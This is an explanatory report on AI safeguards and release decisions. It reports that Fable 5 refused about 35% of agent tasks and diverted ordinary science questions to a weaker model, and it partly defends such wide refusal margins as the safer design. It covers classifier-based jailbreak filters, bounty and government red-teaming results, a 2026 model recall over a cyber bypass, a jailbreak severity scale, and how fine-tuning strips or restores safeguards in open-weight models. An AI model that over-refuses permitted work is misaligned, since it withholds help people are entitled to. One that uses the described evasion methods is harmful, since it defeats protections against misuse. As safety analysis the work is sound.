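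How much it helps to replace a weak cryptographic method depends on what the method was used for. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can see. An eavesdropper who records everything and later learns to work out the key can read the whole conversation, even if both computers have since switched to a stronger method. Other methods produce digital signatures, which prove who sent something. A forged signature works only on someone who still accepts the old method, so retiring that method removes most of the danger.

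Cryptographers use a simple inequality, named after Michele Mosca, to decide whether a switch will come in time. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years needed to switch, and z the years until an adversary can break the old method. Some secrets will come out too early if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 30 years, the hospital needs six months to switch to a new encryption method, and an adversary will be able to break the old one in five years. Even an instant switch would protect only what the hospital sends afterwards. An adversary who recorded its traffic yesterday could still read it in five years, 25 years too early.

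The joint statement supports only part of this argument. The weaknesses have always existed, so any message that relied on an affected method was less secure than its sender believed. Switching to the new standards, which don't share these weaknesses, helps protect future messages. But the companies did not mention recorded traffic, name the affected methods or say how much computing power an attack would take. If the weaknesses affect only signatures, they do not expose recorded conversations.

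Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks older connections might become readable much sooner than people expected. He infers from the list of methods the NSA told operators to look for that the weakness probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most older connections. His inference is reasonable, but the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken these curves.

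According to Soghoian, a reliable source told Schneier that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but cryptographers call a curve broken when any attack on it needs much less work than the best previous one. The best publicly known ordinary attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 268 million times faster, but almost no one could carry it out.

Organisations can limit some of the damage without knowing these details. For example, they can change a password they once sent over an old connection, which makes any recorded copy useless, but they can't change a patient's medical history.

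## The release, recall and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after testers had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users because of a reported bypass, and Anthropic withdrew the model for all users. It returned on 1 July with a new filter. Outsiders can compare what testers found before the release with what other people found just after it, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

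### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the kind of filter that Anthropic later extended for Fable 5. Training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list might permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers of each kind, and the developers then have them translated, rephrased or disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train two filters on this material. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, developers edit the list and generate new training data.

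The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same trick works at every step.

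Testers tried to break an early version of the filters in a two-month contest with prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 active testers spent at least 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and, in an automated test, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

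One report in the contest seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The filter had flagged the harmful answer, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Testers need to attack the whole product, because other parts of the system can fail even when the filter works.

### Five days in public

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic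 announced prizes only on the third day, so a slow start may partly explain why nobody won in the first five days.

The public result is consistent with the result of the earlier contest. In the contest, 3,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate was one per 1,000 hours. The public found one in 3,700 hours. This comparison is rough because the questions differed and some attackers achieve more in an hour than others.

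The challenge favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-maker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have fixed a real product's filters as attacks came in. The challenge therefore measures fairly cleanly how long fixed filters last against new attackers with good feedback.

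### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 2025 design was weak against attacks that made the prompt or the answer look innocent when read alone. They replaced the separate filters with one that reads both together. To save money, they put a cheap filter in front, which passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one. The final version also uses readings of the model's internal activity.

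The researchers counted a breach as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The count of attempts on the final version comes from Anthropic's own summary of the work.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
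| One filter for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

One breach is too few to establish the final version's breach rate. Even if that version were no better than the 2025 design, testers would find one breach or none in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. But the three newer versions together had eight breaches, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so the improvement is probably real. The final version also flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

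When the third version was tested, nobody in the paid contest found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in nearly full detail. Expert testers outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Government testers have also succeeded where contests failed. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve them. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Computer Weekly reports that the institute had bypassed every system it tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

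### What testers found before release

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 adds filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a filter detects such a request, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

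Outside testers in a paid contest had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner had tried harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 had complied with none of the requests. But UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

UK AISI's progress is more informative than the contest in which attackers found no universal jailbreak. In the 2025 public challenge, attackers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's filters had been exactly as hard to beat, attackers would have found none in a 1,000-hour contest about 76% of the time (e^(−1000/3700)). The public can also put in 1,000 hours quickly. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million spends an hour a day trying to break it, they will reach that total in ten days.

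Anthropic said that probably nobody could completely prevent universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used them widely. It therefore began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that its staff could investigate new attacks.

### Nineteen days without the model

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

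The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards and that Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them. In one case, the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

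Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that known technique, and earlier work on rapid repair suggests that such filters do somewhat less well on variants. Anthropic published no comparable figure for variants, although it says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

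### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". The margin is meant to ensure that if a jailbreak fools the filter only slightly, it unlocks some of these requests but not the dangerous ones.

Suppose a filter scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests start at 80. If the filter blocks scores of 80 and above, a disguise that lowers the score by five points lets through requests that should have scored 80 to 84. If it blocks scores of 50 and above, a disguise that lowers the score by 20 points lets through requests that should have scored 50 to 69, but the filter still blocks a request that should have scored 80, because it now scores 60. The attacker has to lower the score by more than 30 points to get a dangerous request through.

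The 30-point margin blocks every honest request that scores between 50 and 79. It also does little against a disguise that makes a dangerous request look completely ordinary, as a good universal jailbreak might. Safety margins in bridges work because engineers know roughly how loads vary, but nobody knows how far the next disguise will lower a request's score.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model, and this mostly burdened people doing technical work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. It treated science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to Opus 4.8. The 30-day storage rule, which was meant to help Anthropic repair its safeguards, also deterred one group of outside testers. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test,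 declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept copies of the foundation's secret questions.

A wide margin does have an advantage for safeguards that must work the first time, because a developer can correct a wrongful refusal later but not a dangerous answer. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked. It then consulted experts, rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter. The change cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Starting broad let it learn mainly from false alarms, which do far less harm than missed attacks.

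### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic says the Amazon finding falls within the safety margin. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight weaker models that Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Withdrawing Fable 5 takes almost nothing away from an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere without a jailbreak.

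This is strong evidence that the reported answers were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Someone who can get Fable 5 to look for flaws in one program might use it on another and find a flaw that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set the model apart, but it has not published the tests that would let outsiders judge what else the technique could make the model do. On 12 June the government had even less information than outsiders have now.

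The argument for acting first is that the worst misuse of the model could cost far more than a recall. Suppose a recall costs $1 billion and the worst misuse would cost $1 trillion. The recall is then worthwhile if the bypass adds more than a one-in-1,000 chance of that misuse. Nobody could have ruled out a chance that small within a few hours. The government may have reasoned this way, though it did not explain its reasoning in its letter.

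Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would halt nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Its objection is persuasive against a general rule of recalling any model whose safeguards can be bypassed. Some bypass will always exist, so a recall has to depend on what the bypass adds to an attacker's abilities, which takes time to measure.

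The order was also badly matched to the danger. It restricted users by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, an American who knew the technique could have kept using it. And it took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic points out that defenders routinely do the kind of work shown in the Amazon report.

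Another claimed bypass led to a similar argument over definitions. Within days of the launch, the hacker Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. That is a sensible test of harm, but it means outsiders can't tell from a screenshot whether a safeguard has failed. The attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* don't resolve the question either, because they targeted Fable 5 without its product filters.

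### A scale for jailbreaks

After the recall Anthropic proposed a common scale of severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
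- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0, however it scores on the other questions. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors might raise if one answer from the model reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to repair the safeguard.

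Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today rates CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0. However, Anthropic drew up the scale just after an incident that it had good reason to want classed as minor.

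Comparing the help a jailbreak gives with the help existing tools give is the right way to decide whether to recall one model, but it would be a poor measure of overall danger. If several companies release models that help with serious attacks, a jailbreak of the next such model will score low because the help is already available, even though the world has become more dangerous.

The scale is also hardest to use when a new jailbreak first appears, because assessors have to run tests to learn how many targets it works on and what other models can do. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is setting up a team to watch for reports day and night, which should shorten the delay before countermeasures start.

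### What a recall can repair

A recall cuts the number of breaches per day in the earlier formula for expected loss to zero, because attackers can't use the hosted model while the developer works on a fix. This let Anthropic spend more than two weeks on a fix that it might otherwise have had to rush. OpenAI fixed the weakness in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a recall isn't always needed.

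A recall can't take back answers the model has already given. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and anyone who had found the same technique could have kept the results. Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days, so its staff could search for earlier uses of the technique and work out whom to warn, but they couldn't undo any theft or attack that had already happened.

The recall also depended on somebody reporting the bypass. Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners, and its researchers had no reason to keep the technique secret. A hostile group with a better technique would have told nobody, and to outsiders the safeguard would still have appeared to work.

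It is also unclear whether Fable 5's first encounter counts as a pass. Testers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic said on 30 June that none had yet been discovered. But Amazon's researchers had found a narrow bypass, as Anthropic had expected someone would. Someone who started with no idea how often such safeguards hold would estimate the chance of success next time at two in three after one pass, or one in three after one failure. The estimate therefore depends more on how failure is defined than on anything the episode revealed about the filters.

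### After the return

In June the government treated Fable 5's ability to find software vulnerabilities for outsiders as grounds for a recall. Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.1, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. The company gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is better at hacking, but says its filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Allowing these searches is consistent with Anthropic's view that the Amazon finding was minor, although Anthropic made both judgements.

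Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also opened a permanent programme for outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. But Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. UK AISI was the only outside tester Anthropic had named as making progress towards a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release.

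## Decisions that cannot be reversed: publishing model weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because it had never published the model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. After the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People went on to download them more than three million times a month, and OpenAI can't take back those copies.

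A developer who is unsure whether a safeguard will work has to decide how much to find out before publishing a model's weights. Economists worked out the logic of such decisions in the 1970s while studying forests and wild land.

### What waiting is worth

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner can put off the road and build it later, but can't bring back the forest once it is destroyed. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached a similar conclusion about developing natural areas. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

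Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, express it as a formula. Let P be the future benefit of preserving the land and D the future benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. If E stands for the average over all the possibilities, then

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The first term is the average result if the planner learns the true values before picking the better option, and the second is the average result if the planner has to pick now. The first is never smaller than the second, and they are equal if nothing the planner could learn would change the decision.

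In their partly hypothetical example, a remote area of Mexico contains a wild relative of corn that breeders might turn into a perennial crop. The expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from developing the land and only $0.8 billion from preserving it. But research might show that the plant is worth more than the development, which gives preservation an option value of $328 million. The planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefit is at least $328 million more than that of preserving it. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible step can be right when the immediate benefits are large enough.

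Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose it brings a benefit of 100 if the safeguards are sound and a loss of 500 if they are not. If the developer thinks there is a 90% chance they are sound, publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. A developer who could find out for certain would publish only if the safeguards were sound, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. The option value is the difference, 50.

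Real trials cost something and miss some flaws. Suppose the developer first offers the model only on its own servers, at a cost of 20, and this trial reveals a share d of serious flaws. If it reveals one, the developer keeps the weights private and gains nothing. The plan is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 500 − 20 = 20 + 50d

This is more than 40 only if d is above 0.4. A trial that would catch a serious flaw three times in ten is worth 35, so the developer would do better to publish straight away, whereas one that would catch it six times in ten is worth 50. The case for delay therefore depends on how likely the trial is to catch a serious flaw, and a developer who proposes a trial should be able to say which flaws it would expose.

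A larger possible loss doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for a trial. If unsound safeguards would cause a loss of 5,000, publishing at once is worth −410, and the developer should keep the weights private unless it gets strong evidence that the safeguards are sound. After a clean result from a trial that catches half of all flaws, the chance of a flaw is still about 5%, and the expected loss of about 263 outweighs the expected benefit of 95. The trial would have to catch more than 86% of flaws to be worth running.

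### Training a model to resist tampering

The 90% in this example is hard to justify for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can change them. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have responded by looking for safeguards that survive retraining. They usually measure resistance in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. A few steps are enough to undo ordinary refusal training, according to the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

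*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that it stays safe after them. The paper reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even with hundreds of steps of retraining.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR and another method, RepNoise. They first repeated the inventors' own attacks five times each, with some random variation between runs. For three attacks on TAR, the inventors had reported that the retrained model answered at most about 45% of questions on dangerous biology correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The inventors' figures fell within the range of the new results, so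 they were real but came from too few runs.

An attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If each run had a one-in-five chance of working, ten runs would succeed at least once 89% of the time. TAR's main result was reported as an average over 28 attacks, which is the wrong summary for a safeguard that has to hold against all of them. When Qi and colleagues retrained the TAR model on text that did not contain the restricted knowledge, much of that knowledge came back, so TAR had apparently hidden it without removing it.

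Qi and colleagues compare such methods to safes rather than dismissing them as useless. Testers certify a safe against a stated kind of attack. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited promise about a model, but someone who has downloaded the model can keep attacking it without worrying, as a burglar must, about being caught.

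Later work found that safeguards built to resist retraining can still fail against other kinds of tampering. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used a different kind of tampering on TAR and a similar safeguard, and attack success rose from below 10% in nearly every test to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete standard. Another weakness of this research is that each group has used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks, so developers can at least compare safeguards on equal terms.

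### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. They identified these documents by searching for suspicious terms. In one version, a small language model then reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

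The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training could resist. Retraining on harmless text did not bring the missing knowledge back, which suggests that the models had never acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

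Filtering has a weakness that retraining tests don't show. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This is true of a single fact, but less so of a long project where the hard part is combining many facts.

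The tests also measured knowledge of facts, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help with a weapon. The original multiple-choice questions were a poor test even of facts, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that retraining a model for ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single graphics chip and costs roughly $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. Collecting the data may be harder than the retraining, particularly where the dangerous knowledge isn't publicly available.

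Maiwald and colleagues ran a similar experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

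The computing power needed for recovery rose faster than model size, with a model 20 times larger needing roughly 50 times as much. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. This is a long extrapolation from small protein models, but it suggests that size alone won't put recovery out of reach for a well-funded group.

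In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also resisted retraining ten times better than a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

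The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine, which is different from how hard it would be to teach it later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this distinction precise. It defines resistance to retraining by the time an attack takes:

τ = the first step t at which the model's expected loss on the attacker's data is at or below ε

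Here the loss measures how badly the model does on the dangerous task, and ε is the level that satisfies the attacker. A model can contain no information about the task and still have a small τ if it learns quickly. A good chemistry student who has never read about explosives could learn about them much faster than someone who has never studied chemistry.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98% of the dangerous material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Developers can instead confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training and delete that part before release. Such methods can still work when the developer has labelled only half of the harmful examples. The developer could also keep the complete version on its own servers for trusted users.

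So far, filtering training data seems to work better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can create a fairly durable safeguard, but removing a narrow topic, or examples of a general tendency such as rudeness, does not. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

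### A worst-case test before release

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its skills in biology and hacking.

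Refusals fell to nearly zero. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, on one of four internal biology tests. It scored lower on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Extra training barely improved performance in hacking. Without hints, none of the models completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks.

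The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this retraining had not brought the model to High capability in either field. This is much better evidence than the released model's refusal rate, because an attacker would remove refusals first. Testing a retrained model also raises d in the earlier example, because it looks for flaws that a hosted trial could miss.

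But a worst-case test shows only the worst result the testers achieved. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that training the model on the documents they had filtered out might have improved it further. The margin may also have been narrow, since OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The test also suggested that OpenAI's own filtering had little effect. The company had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the relevant documents, which may explain why their models changed so much more.

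Testers also can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. The weights will still be available when attackers have better training methods, better data and stronger AI models to do the engineering. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an AI can do this work, tamper resistance depends mostly on how much the attack costs. A test result from August 2025 should therefore be reported with its date. However, an old model also adds less and less to what attackers can get elsewhere, which helps the developer.

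### Is the same help already public?

The main argument for publishing a model that carries some risk is that withholding it protects almost nobody if attackers can already download equivalent help. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

In the worked example, this argument changes the answer. Suppose 80% of the harm from unsound safeguards would happen anyway through other models. The loss due to publishing falls from 500 to 100, and publishing at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Even a perfect trial would prevent an expected loss of only 10, which is less than the 20 deducted for running it, so the trial is never worthwhile. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore check it carefully. Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained version of gpt-oss with other companies' models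 that had not been retrained, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

Like Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, the argument ignores risk that builds up over many releases. If ten releases each raise the best public score by three points, each adds little, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say that developers should also look at the absolute level of risk. Unlike a comparison with the previous release, a fixed limit on dangerous capability would stop the series at some point.

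The hacking ability of open-weight models is rising quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by UK AISI in July 2026, compared them with hosted models on 70 short hacking tasks and several longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the longer attacks. The best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the hosted ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Bengio and colleagues had estimated the gap in general ability at about a year.

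UK AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to get the most out of them. The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs many attempts may prefer a cheaper model even if it is less capable.

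The gap gives defenders time to use the best hosted models before attackers can run something similar without restrictions. The hosted models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in hacking ability in April 2026. If the same gap applied to them, equivalent open-weight models would have been due between August and November, although UK AISI warns that its results don't predict this.

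A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", led the AI writer Nathan Lambert to reconsider his position on open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes the wave as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. A rise in disclosures is weak evidence against open weights in particular, since defenders using hosted models also find and report flaws.

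### What people gain from open weights

Keeping weights private has a downside, because publishing them brings large benefits. UK AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and can adapt it to their work. They can also rely on it because no provider can change it or take it away, though a release is dangerous for the same reason that nobody can recall it. The customers who lost Fable 5 for nineteen days would have valued that reliability.

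Open weights help safety research too. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. The hidden-objective experiment suggested that outsiders who can study a model's weights and training data may find problems the developer missed. Once the weights are public, however, the developer can fix those problems only in later models.

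*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) discusses this kind of situation. The usual argument for waiting assumes that information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn something only by developing, the case for some development is stronger. An oil company, for example, may have to drill a few exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. But it doesn't have to develop the whole field, and an AI developer doesn't have to begin by publishing its most capable model.

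### Hosted access and staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop if something goes wrong. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. The company had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so it has a stake in this recommendation, but it accepts that published weights cannot be recalled. It asks both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

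| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still do about a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Which jailbreaks work and how people use the model | Repair the safeguard or withdraw the model |
| Hosted access with retraining | How the model behaves after some kinds of tampering | Block users or withdraw the feature |
| Weights for selected testers | What skilled people can do with full control | Cancel publication, provided that nobody leaks a copy |
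| Published weights of a smaller model | What strangers do with full control | Keep the larger model private |
| Published weights of the full model | What strangers do with that model | Warn people and improve the next model |

Hosted access is the safest way to begin, but it reveals little about tampering. Suppose half of the serious flaws are jailbreaks or unexpected uses, and the other half appear only when someone changes the weights. A hosted trial that catches 60% of the first group and none of the second has a d of 0.3, which makes it worth 35 in the original example. Retraining tests that cost 5 and catch 60% of the second group also have a d of 0.3, but they are worth 90 − 35 − 5 = 50. With these numbers, a developer who plans to publish weights should pay for the retraining tests first.

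The loss from hosted access may be much less than 20, however, because people can use the model during the trial. If they get most of the benefit and the loss from the delay is only 5, the hosted trial is also worth 50, and it would be worthwhile for any d above 0.1. The loss depends on who the users are. A company that wants a chatbot loses little by waiting for the weights, while a hospital that can't send records to an outside server gets no benefit until the weights are released.

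A delay can also be worthwhile even if it reveals no flaws. If defenders used the time to repair enough software to halve the possible loss, from 500 to 250, publishing afterwards would be worth 90 − 25 − 20 = 45, compared with 40 for publishing at once. This gain comes from preparation rather than option value. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the defenders lose the time that the delay was meant to give them.

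## Proofs and designs that cover attacks nobody has thought of

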